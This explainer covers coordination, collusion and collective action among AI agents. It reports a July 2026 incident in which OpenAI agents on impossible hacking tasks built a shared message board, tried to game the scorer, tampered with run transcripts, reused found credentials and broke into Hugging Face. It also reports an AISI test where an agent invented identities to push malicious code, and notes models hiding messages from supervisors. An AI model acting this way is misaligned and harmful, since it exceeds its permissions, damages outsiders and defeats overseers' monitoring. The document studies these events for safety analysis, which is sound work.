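# Groups of AI agents: coordination, factions, conflict and collective action

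## What does it mean for AI agents to act as a group?

A group of AI agents is a set of AI systems that pursue a common aim and adjust their actions to one another. Developers set up some of these groups on purpose, for example to split a large programming job into parts. Others form without a plan, when agents with separate tasks come across a way to exchange information and start working together. Groups can divide labour and settle on rules, but they can also split into factions or sabotage one another. Much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from economics and political science, where researchers have long studied why some groups of people act together while others, with as much to gain, do not.

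### Models, instances and agents

Training produces a *model*, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. A company can run a thousand copies of a model at once. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own task and its own *context*, the text it is working from (instructions, earlier steps, messages).

An *agent* is a model running in a loop with tools. A program gives the model a task, and the model's output names an action, such as opening a file or sending a message. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense, though the boundary is vague. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey by more than forty researchers, uses the word only for more autonomous and goal-directed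 systems and notes that the line is not always clear.

Developers often run agents inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Agents in separate sandboxes cannot affect each other unless the sandboxes have something in common, but they often do. A *shared channel* is any place where one agent can leave something that another can read, whether or not anyone built it for messages. Examples include a chat tool, a common folder and the comment field of a public website. *Unsanctioned coordination* occurs when agents use such a channel to work together although their developer or operator meant them to work separately.

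### A thousand copies and a thousand people

It is tempting to picture a thousand instances of one model as a thousand employees. The comparison misleads in several ways.

Instances of the same AI model have identical weights, so they differ only in their contexts, whereas human employees differ in upbringing, skill and loyalty. Two instances with the same context behave in nearly the same way, apart from the randomness that developers build into the choice of words. Copying is also cheap, because a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances, as Hammond and colleagues note. The size of a group therefore depends mostly on how much computing power somebody will pay for.

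AI agents that derive from one model may find it easier to predict one another, because an instance can estimate what another would do from what it would do itself. But they also share weaknesses, which can make a majority vote among them less reliable. If each of a thousand people has a 30% chance of misreading a clause in a contract, independently of the rest, a majority vote among them will almost never be wrong. But if a thousand instances of one model vote on a clause that the model tends to misread, most of them will make the same mistake and the majority will be wrong. Hammond and colleagues expect security holes and biases to be shared in the same way wherever many agents run on a few similar models.

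AI agents usually lack a lasting reputation. Someone who cheats a colleague will probably meet that colleague again, but an AI instance usually ends with its task, and the next one starts without any record of what happened. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to attract little trust by default, partly because an operator can create or delete them so easily. They suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, which would allow reputation systems like those of online marketplaces. Agents lack lasting reputations because of how people deploy them today, and developers could change that.

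### Four situations that look alike from outside

Many agents doing similar things at the same moment may or may not be a group.

In an *arranged team*, one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task, hands out the parts and collects the results. A restaurant kitchen under a head chef works this way. Whoever built the team knows its members and can read the orchestrator's instructions.

A group can also *form by itself*. Drivers stopped by a fallen tree may work together to clear the road, although nobody put them in charge of it. Agents can do the same once they have a shared channel and compatible aims, and their operator may not know that the group exists. It has become harder to distinguish teams that someone built from those that formed spontaneously. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how OpenAI presented multi-agent systems as formal hierarchies at its 2025 developer conference,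 whereas its newer agents create their own structure to suit the task.

Some agents *merely behave alike*. On the first hot Saturday of the year, thousands of families drive to the same beach and block the road, not because they agreed to but because they saw the same forecast and had the same idea. Copies of one model are especially prone to this, since the same weights tend to produce the same response to the same situation. An observer might suspect a plan, but intercepting messages or removing a leader can't stop the behavior, because there are none.

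Agents with *opposed aims* may interact a great deal without forming a group. When a landlord and a tenant haggle over the rent, each adjusts every offer to the other's last one, but one side's gain is largely the other's loss. If each sends an AI agent to haggle, the agents' aims are opposed in the same way.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups of people and machines, classifies group tasks by what counts as success. Coordination succeeds when the members' choices fit together. Cooperation is more demanding, because each member has to keep giving up something for everyone's benefit. In competition, a member succeeds by gaining an advantage over the others. A finding about one kind of task may not have been tested on another, so an experiment in which agents agree on a meeting time is poor evidence about whether they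 would make sacrifices for one another.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives agree.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that have the same objective and ought to cooperate. In a small experiment included in the survey, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. On the same simulated road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The trained copies failed because they followed conflicting conventions, not because GPT-3.5 is a weak model by present standards.

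*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives partly differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word more broadly than most people do, to cover any outcome that could be improved for at least one party without making another worse off. Economists say that such an outcome lies off the Pareto frontier. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing that depletes a shared fishery. Their mildest example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. One such assistant is a nuisance, but if every diner had one, restaurants would be fully booked and still have half their tables empty.

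*Collusion is* cooperation that people do not want, usually because it comes at the expense of someone outside the group. From 2017, German petrol stations adopted software that adapts prices to the market. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and they take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted their pricing to collude. They infer this from the margins, without assuming that the programs exchanged messages. Collusion is a more specific worry in AI safety because several schemes for keeping advanced AI in check have one AI system examine another's work, and these schemes depend on the two systems not working together.

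Which of the three problems people should worry about most will probably change over time. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect conflict and collusion to fade in the same way, because these problems come from the agents' objectives, and more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

### Why a cure for one failure can feed another

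The abilities agents need to avoid miscoordination are much the same as those they need to collude. For example, agents with identical objectives can solve a coordination problem by communicating, since one can announce what it will do and the rest can adapt. But two pricing agents can use the same channel to fix a price, and an agent and the agent that checks its work can use it to agree on what their human supervisor gets to see. Closing the channel protects against both kinds of collusion, but it also causes more collisions among agents that had good reason to talk. Letting agents talk under supervision is a compromise, but it may not prevent collusion, because Hammond and colleagues review experiments in which language models hid messages inside ordinary-looking text.

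Trust can also help or harm. Agents that can bind themselves to a promise, or that have a reputation to lose, can settle disputes that would otherwise turn into conflict. But an agent that can make a believable promise can also make a believable threat, and Hammond and colleagues warn that this could enable extortion. A price-fixing ring is also more stable when its members can rely on one another.

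Running every agent on the same model gives them common habits, which reduces miscoordination, but an agent that examines a copy of itself has the same blind spots as the copy. A developer can instead reward the examiner for finding faults, so that the two agents have opposed aims. This guards against collusion by building in some conflict. Hemmatian and colleagues make the general point that a network structure suited to one task can harm another. Whether it is safe for agents to be good at cooperating therefore depends on which agents are cooperating, and against whom.

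### The collective action problem

A common interest and a way to talk are still not enough to make a group act. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest do not naturally act on it, contrary to what many social scientists then believed. He reasoned that everyone in the group receives the benefit, while each member bears the burden of its own contribution.

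Suppose ten households share a private road. Every $100 that a household puts into repairs makes the road $300 better in total, or $30 better for each household. One household's gain or loss then depends on how many of the others pay:

| Other households that pay | This household pays | This household does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$70 | $0 |
| 5 | +$80 | +$150 |
| 9 | +$200 | +$270 |

In every row the household does $70 better by not paying. The households face a *collective action problem* because if all ten reason this way, nobody pays and everyone ends up with nothing, although each could have been $200 better off. The household in the bottom right-hand corner is *free-riding*, which means enjoying what a group produces without contributing to it.

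More generally, if a contribution costs *c* and produces a total benefit *b* that *n* members share equally, the problem arises when *b*/*n* < *c* < *b*. The contribution is then worth making for the group but not for the member. If only two households shared the road, each $100 would return $150 to the household that spent it, so both would pay. Olson therefore exempted small groups from his strictest conclusion, though he thought that they too would usually contribute less than is best for them. He also noticed that members with a large stake tend to pay for the rest. If one of the ten households used the road so heavily that it received $120 of every $300 in benefit, it would gain by paying alone, and its neighbours would benefit without paying.

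Olson argued that large groups need coercion, such as taxes, or a separate reward that only contributors receive. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that his claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The claim is too strong as a prediction about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes Ostrom's research on shared natural resources, which found that under certain conditions users can prevent overuse without state regulation or private ownership. People are more willing to contribute because they care what others think of them, but they hate being the only one contributing, which discourages them.

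How far this applies to AI agents depends on what each agent is trying to achieve. If all ten agents aim for the good of the whole road, each weighs the full $300 benefit against the $100 cost and contributes. They then face only a coordination problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from a collective action problem because it is caused by missing information rather than clashing interests. If the ten agents work for ten different owners, or if a developer scores each one separately, each agent again loses $70 by contributing. Olson allowed that a group of altruists might escape his argument but dismissed the possibility as having little practical importance. It may matter a good deal for AI agents, since developers can give many agents exactly the same goal.

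Copies complicate the free-rider argument, which assumes that one member's choice has little effect on what the others choose. An instance that expects its copies to reason as it does might conclude that either all ten will pay or none will, and that it should pay because $200 is better than nothing. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in 1983, and Hammond and colleagues list it among the possible routes to cooperation between similar agents. However, one instance's payment is only evidence that its copies will pay, not a cause, and decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence is a good reason to act. The argument is also weaker in practice when instances have different contexts, because they are then not perfect copies.

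Whether an agent contributes may also depend on who benefits. *In-group bias* is treating members of one's own group better than outsiders solely because they are members. A manager shows it by preferring a graduate of his own university over an equally good candidate. An agent would show it by accepting a claim from a copy of itself and rejecting the same claim, on the same evidence, from a different model. This bias can help to produce a *faction*, a subset of agents that deal with and agree with one another more than with the rest. Factions rarely break completely with the whole group. Olson observed that rival factions in an organisation normally keep some interest in common, since otherwise they would have no reason to maintain the organisation.

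### Why the subject became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves into teams, without being told to, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging them.

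## How do separate agents find one another and organise?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face started without any contact with one another. OpenAI ran each in its own sandbox, gave it a test to pass and meant it to work alone. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. By then they had names, mailboxes, job assignments and a veto procedure, none of which came from their instructions.

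*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organised. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third took part for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what single agents did. A transcript includes the agent's *chain of thought*, text that the model writes before it acts. The investigators usually rely on that text when they report what an agent believed or wanted.

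### Separate sandboxes, one shared server

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to reach a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it broke in. A program called the scorer then decides whether the agent has passed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag. They didn't intend this, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI counted 198 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved.

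On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in parallel, some with budgets large enough to last for days. The agents fetched software from the same internal server, which did not keep their activity separate, so an agent that looked closely could see what others were downloading. OpenAI had set up the server to deliver software, but it also worked as a shared channel.

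Agents with impossible tasks kept searching that server for a way out, which agents with solvable tasks had little reason to do. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 198 unsolved ones, and that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part. The 1,200 agents were therefore an unusual minority of those OpenAI was running, and the incident is weak evidence about what agents do when they can finish their tasks.

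About 95% of the agents in the attack were also copies of one research model, which OpenAI never meant to release and had trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test.

### A board that came back

Agents had built such boards before. OpenAI traces the practice to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not access a file it needed for its task. It left a note on the server asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents started finding such notes and adding their own. By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity.

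A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to the board again. They connected it to a run of ExploitGym but advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased all the messages. It also closed the routes agents had used to gain control of the old server. It approved a restart of the tests on 7 July. By the next afternoon, agents were leaving messages for one another again, using a different method.

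OpenAI attributes the quick return to the research model's training, which took place while the model could still find the earlier board and which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. On this account, deleting the messages by wiping the server did not remove the behaviour because it was in the model's weights.

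But an agent that is stuck and can see traces of others nearby might think of asking them for help whatever its training, so a habit may not have been necessary. Both explanations could be true, and I see no way to tell them apart using the published evidence.

### A request for help

The agent that started the main board in July later called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had been searching the server for anything useful and had discovered that it could leave entries there. About seven hours later, it concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the only output that the flaw affected. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the server. It reasoned that they could read whatever it left and that some of them might have the same task. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas.

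Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

The first message, written in capitals without spaces, consisted of a task name, a remark that the output had "no consumer" and a plea for an idea. It would have puzzled most people, yet agents often seemed to understand such messages at once. The agents had never been in contact, but Wijk and colleagues suggest that they already shared most of the context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

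This likeness probably also explains why agents kept inventing the board separately. When PHASEONE10841 posted, it didn't know that another set of agents had been exchanging messages elsewhere on the server for about five hours. It then misread the response to its post, concluding that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, when in fact the post had prompted many of them to start.

### From notes to conventions

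A busy board soon develops the problems of a busy group chat, where nobody can tell who is answering whom or find the file that someone posted yesterday. Wijk and colleagues sorted most of what agents posted between 7 and 13 July into six kinds:

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas, including replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
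| Coordination, such as claiming a job or blocking a plan | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

Only about one entry in twenty was explicitly about who should do what. The true share is probably higher, because the sorting relied on fixed text patterns and could easily miss instructions within what looked like ordinary replies.

The agents first gave themselves handles, which most took from their task. This helped agents with identical tasks to recognise one another and form teams. In their messages, agents usually named the sender and the addressee and stated whether the message contained a question, an answer or an offer of help. They also began every message with the same two letters, which put it ahead of the clutter in the server's listing. Wijk and colleagues at first doubted that each handle belonged to one agent, but once they had enough transcripts, they could trace nearly every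 message to its writer and found that the handles were mostly consistent.

By the morning of 9 July, agents were sharing files as well. The board accepted only short entries, so the agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and many wrote scripts to send and reassemble them.

Agents took longer to adopt mailboxes. At 21:13 UTC on 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages and announced it on the board, but no other agent ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent had trouble with the length of the main list and created a mailbox too, apparently without having seen the first. It posted instructions and a few minutes later tried to reply to a partner through the partner's mailbox. The partner did not have one yet, so the agent went back to the main list. The partner first used the second agent's mailbox another five hours later, and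 later set up its own.

The idea then spread beyond the pair. One agent looked inside another's mailbox, reasoned that a short list would be easier to handle than the full one, and copied the arrangement within minutes. Its mailbox eventually held 124 entries. Wijk and colleagues count about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July. The agent that first thought of mailboxes had the same reason for wanting one as the later agents, but its attempt failed because a mailbox is useless until another agent writes to it.

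Shared files and tools needed stricter rules, so agents gave them owners. They posted HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to halt work. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B did not respond. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it because that would break the rule. D looked up how another member had handled a similar situation and found that it had waited for a time, then acted. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and held off making changes.

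A veto could also stop an agent from doing something to an outsider. Some agents were working from a computer that agents had broken into, and one of them had found access to an email account. It asked the board for consent to email the owner of a restricted dataset. Another agent vetoed the email as *social engineering* (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea.

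### Assignments and a handover

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. Its handle also started with PHASEONE, and OpenAI redacted the rest. The newcomer asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research, so it posted a file with its findings and unfinished projects. The file immediately saved the newcomer from inspecting a piece of code that an agent had already inspected.

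The newcomer became one of the board's main coordinators. It thought there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it made roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from nearer 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. The estimate is uncertain because it combines two ways of recognising an assignment. Agents that accepted a job often passed parts of it on, so the newcomer's influence extended beyond its own messages. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer.

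It also appointed owners for projects that had stalled. Some of the agents it chose became recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin the recruited agents' own tasks.

Nobody had put this agent in charge, and it had no obvious way to punish an agent that refused. Others may have followed it simply because it had read its predecessor's notes and had plenty of budget, much as volunteer committees are often run by whoever has the most free time. Training may also have helped. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings, which could explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions. Even so, agents other than this one made about nine in ten assignments, so the board was not a hierarchy with a single agent at the top.

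### Where the rules failed

A right to veto is of little use if agents don't have time to exercise it. One agent announced a risky step and said it would go ahead unless another agent objected, but it allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. None came, and the agent went ahead.

Holds also failed. One agent posted a HOLD on a shared repository, then found that someone had overwritten the work in it. It could not tell whether the overwriting was reckless or malicious, and it planned to restore the old version immediately and post a VETO. Another agent noted that many others were ignoring a hold, but still obeyed it. No agent could enforce these rules, so they worked only while enough agents chose to follow them.

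Agents could also read too much into the absence of a rule. One got credentials for a cloud computing service, saw no HOLD on them, and took that as permission to find out what they gave access to. The conventions had developed to keep agents out of one another's way. Apart from occasional cases like the vetoed email, they did little to help anyone outside the group.

The most elaborate repair was the use of digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. Any agent could post under any name, and at about 07:00 UTC on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an action by mistake. About half an hour later, an agent that was coordinating much of that day's work began using signatures. By 10:00, 19 agents had published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day.

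The signatures could prove that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had been honest about its name when it first published the key. They also protected only those who checked them, and at least one agent ran a script because it was signed, without checking the signature.

### A search that rested on a mistake

The agents organised mainly so that those with impossible tasks could get the scorer to pass them anyway. A method that worked for one would probably work for all. Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested how ExploitGym generated its flags. Another later confirmed it, and from then on the agents knew how to produce the right flag for any task.

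But the agents thought this was not enough. They had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They spent days looking for a general way to fool this check, which OpenAI was not actually using. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have got perfect scores simply by submitting the flags they had worked out in the first few hours.

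The agents did not discover this, though there were more than a thousand of them. One reason is probably that an agent normally stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot return to the board to report that it passed. Another may be that copies of one model are likely to misread the same paper in the same way. By 13 July, when the investigation's period ends, the agents had not found the general cheat they were looking for.

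Some bad predictions did not last as long. Agents' sandboxes occasionally crashed and restarted for reasons they did not understand, and agents pooled reports to find a pattern. One agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others quickly pointed out that it hadn't come then. They could catch this error because every agent could see whether a restart happened, whereas none could see how the scorer worked.

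### From a side project to an attack

Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models, and agents hoped to find records there that would reveal how the scorer worked. The search for a way in began as one project among many. The main steps, in UTC, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, about 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 comes across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asks the board for login credentials |
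| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working credentials on the public internet and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose data it should have kept private |
| 11 July, about 06:00 | Participation starts to climb steeply |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and most of the board's traffic concerns the attack |
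| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |

Hundreds of agents changed direction on 11 July because of a discovery. One agent reproduced the first breach and posted its method. Another then dropped its own project, raised an alert and opened a place on the board for organising the new work. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than nine in ten joined in, though some perhaps only briefly.

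This switch was easy because agents were already used to claiming jobs, sharing files and reporting results on the board. They divided the attack into "lanes" and specialised. New coordinators appeared, including the agent that had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. The earlier coordinator played a smaller part, sending out some assignments in the hope that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. It seems to have lost interest when agents found no connection. OpenAI reports that by the time the intrusion ended, agents had gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

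The investigators could not find out what stopped so many agents early on 12 July, and nobody outside OpenAI knows. They think an external process probably killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing an approaching limit on their budgets. The eleven agents that the investigators' software ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by then. Activity had already fallen well below its earlier level when Hugging Face revoked the remaining access on 13 July. Some locked-out agents decided to wait for the service to come back, and one reported on the board that a credential had expired.

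So disagreement did not end the group, and there is no sign that OpenAI broke it up on purpose, since the company's security staff did not connect their own agents with the intrusion until 20 July. The board outlasted most of its users, and a later set of agents rediscovered it after 13 July and adopted the practice of signing messages. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left on the server to regain administrator access there, although the earlier agents had not arranged this handover.

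### How reliable is the account?

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the seven questions with the investigators. Six closely match questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The investigation could cover 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of the transcripts came from the last week of that period. Its scope excluded the May boards, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove anything not already public, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts from chains of thought. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of their choices in drafting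 and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators' data improved considerably between visits. On the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected and which covered perhaps 30% of the relevant activity. For the third, OpenAI supplied around 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the writer of each in the transcripts. They found a likely writer for 99. I would therefore trust the rough counts of agents and messages. I would also trust that the conventions existed, since anyone with access can see them in the messages.

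The stories about particular agents deserve more caution. Wijk and colleagues had far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes, some of them unnoticed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues worry that this made the agents they were studying look better coordinated and more impressive than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed any.

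OpenAI's technical report is only a partial check on the account by Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI drew on their findings in writing it, and they did not see it before publication. The two accounts agree on the outline but differ in some details. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, whereas OpenAI counts 14. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own runs. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, but OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

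The larger difference is in how unusual the incident seems. OpenAI calls it an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. That may be true of the attack, but it is harder to accept about the organising, since OpenAI's own chronology has agents leaving notes for one another in May, June and July. Several researchers at the company also told the investigators that the models had generally tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

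### Leaving messages in public

Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, agents in a British government test tried something similar on the open internet. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

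In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the security alert, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and other things it left behind, and later agents found and followed them. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these had permission to use the internet, so they could reach a shared channel without breaking out of anything. One agent only had to expect that others like it would look in the same place.

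AISI describes nothing on the scale of the July board, which had coordinators and rules, and its evidence comes from a handful of runs under permissive conditions. AISI had switched off the models' filters against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It is also unsure how far the agents understood that their actions were real. Still, most of the actions came from another company's model, so improvised collaboration is less likely to be only a quirk of how OpenAI trains its agents. In some runs, much as at OpenAI, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. In others, an agent overstepped its limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

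## Why do agents join a group effort, even at their own cost?

OpenAI's July test scored each agent on its own task, so Olson's argument predicts free-riding. An agent on the message board could have read the others' posts, spent its budget on its own task and waited for another agent to find a way past the scorer. Few seem to have done so, since more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face.

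Wijk and colleagues describe two ways agents could have free-ridden. An agent might work only on its own task while encouraging others to do research that helps everyone, or it might try to get agents with different tasks to work on its task instead. The researchers noticed neither. A small fraction of agents stayed with their own tasks, and agents generally preferred work that would help with those tasks, but many joined whatever project was under way without much thought about what they would gain.

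Some free-riding may have gone unseen. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve AI searches over the full set of transcripts, including one for agents that helped their peers but none for free-riders. The count of 533 agents also leaves out any that took what they needed from the board and left within a few hours.

### What the agents hoped to find

To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read 100 transcripts. These belonged to agents that joined during the busiest hour, from about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. The readers tagged each one with every motive it had expressed:

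| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier runs in a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a share of the divided work | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent was supposed to attack | 25 |
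| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

The tags overlap, and each agent has between three and four on average. When the readers had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. These two motives are hard to separate because a record of someone else's run might also reveal how the scorer worked.

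Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags carefully. The tags also depend on what agents wrote before acting, which may not reflect why they acted. The sample covers agents that joined in a rush after others had shown the attack could work, and the few that started it may have had different reasons.

Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. JAN183411, the first agent to run its own commands on the company's servers, knew that another agent had already searched one set of records and found nothing. It reasoned that there might be other records, that even failed attempts could contain new ideas, and that it had a large budget left and could help others. Its reasons combined self-interest, curiosity, spare budget and generosity, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

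### Why joining cost so little

Agents have a reason to free-ride only if contributing uses up something they want to keep. Many agents on the board were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had no better use for their budgets. Posting a discovery took little effort, and the agent that posted it could still use it. An agent that found a general way to fool the scorer would also have benefited as much as any other agent. Similarly, drivers stuck behind a fallen tree could each leave the work to the others, but they have little else to do while they wait.

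Much of the help that agents gave one another may have been an indirect way of helping themselves, even when it did nothing directly for the helper's own task. One agent considered looking through the history of a software fix for a peer. It noted that this would not benefit its own task, but reasoned that the peer might use the time saved to find a method that worked for everyone.

Direct exchange was rare. Wijk and colleagues found a few cases, including two agents that agreed to watch each other's files in case one crashed. Most agents shared what they had without asking for anything in return. One worried that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to others with deadlines, though it also noted that its instructions did not mention helping and that the board was risky. Another helped partly out of intellectual interest.

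### Experiments that could end a run

It is harder to explain why agents risked failing their own tasks. Several of the board's projects needed information that an agent could get only by endangering its own run, and some agents agreed to take that risk.

One such project tried to observe the scoring, which takes place only after an agent has stopped running. An agent called 49903 realised that an agent could leave behind a script that would post a message to the board when the scorer opened the file containing the flag. A fault in the script could interrupt the scoring and cause the agent that had set it up to fail, and that agent would never see the result. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it on 9 July. A few of their scripts posted messages, but these showed only that something had opened the file. One of the board's main coordinators then had other agents recruit more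 volunteers. No recruit succeeded on 10 July. On 11 July, a recruit with technical help from several other agents got the beginning of the scorer's command posted to the board.

In a second kind of test, a volunteer crashed the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier copy that agents had prepared would load in its place. If the copy did not load, the volunteer could not recover the original and would almost certainly fail. One agent got permission for such a test on condition that it accepted "permadeath". It decided to go ahead, believing the scorer would disqualify it anyway.

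Agents also tried to make their own sandboxes restart. In an early case, agent 53927, which had little budget left, agreed to try after another agent urged it to. It promised to report back but never did, and its transcript ends just after the attempt. Within about ten minutes, other agents were telling everyone not to repeat the test.

Tampering with transcripts may have ended more runs. On the evening of 9 July, an agent warned the others to stop one tampering experiment because all the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, compared with at most four in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment was to blame.

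### How recruiters applied pressure

Some volunteers needed prompting. The agent KAM1196A had promised to take part in a test that could destroy its target, reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to delay the test by two hours. A recruiter urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A was already "poisoned" and had no score to lose, and that the result would save hundreds of others.

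"Poisoned" was the agents' word for having seen the worked-out flag for one's own task. They expected the scorer to disqualify them for it.

KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it concluded that fairness, consistency and the benefit to many others all favoured the test, and it decided to keep its commitment. Wijk and colleagues are not sure that it followed through. They also pieced the recruiter's message together from two fragments.

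KAM1196A treated its earlier promise as a reason to act, which is odd because an agent that is about to stop running has no reputation to protect. The recruiter's motives are also unclear. It would learn the result without taking the risk, so it could have sent the same message even if it cared only about its own score.

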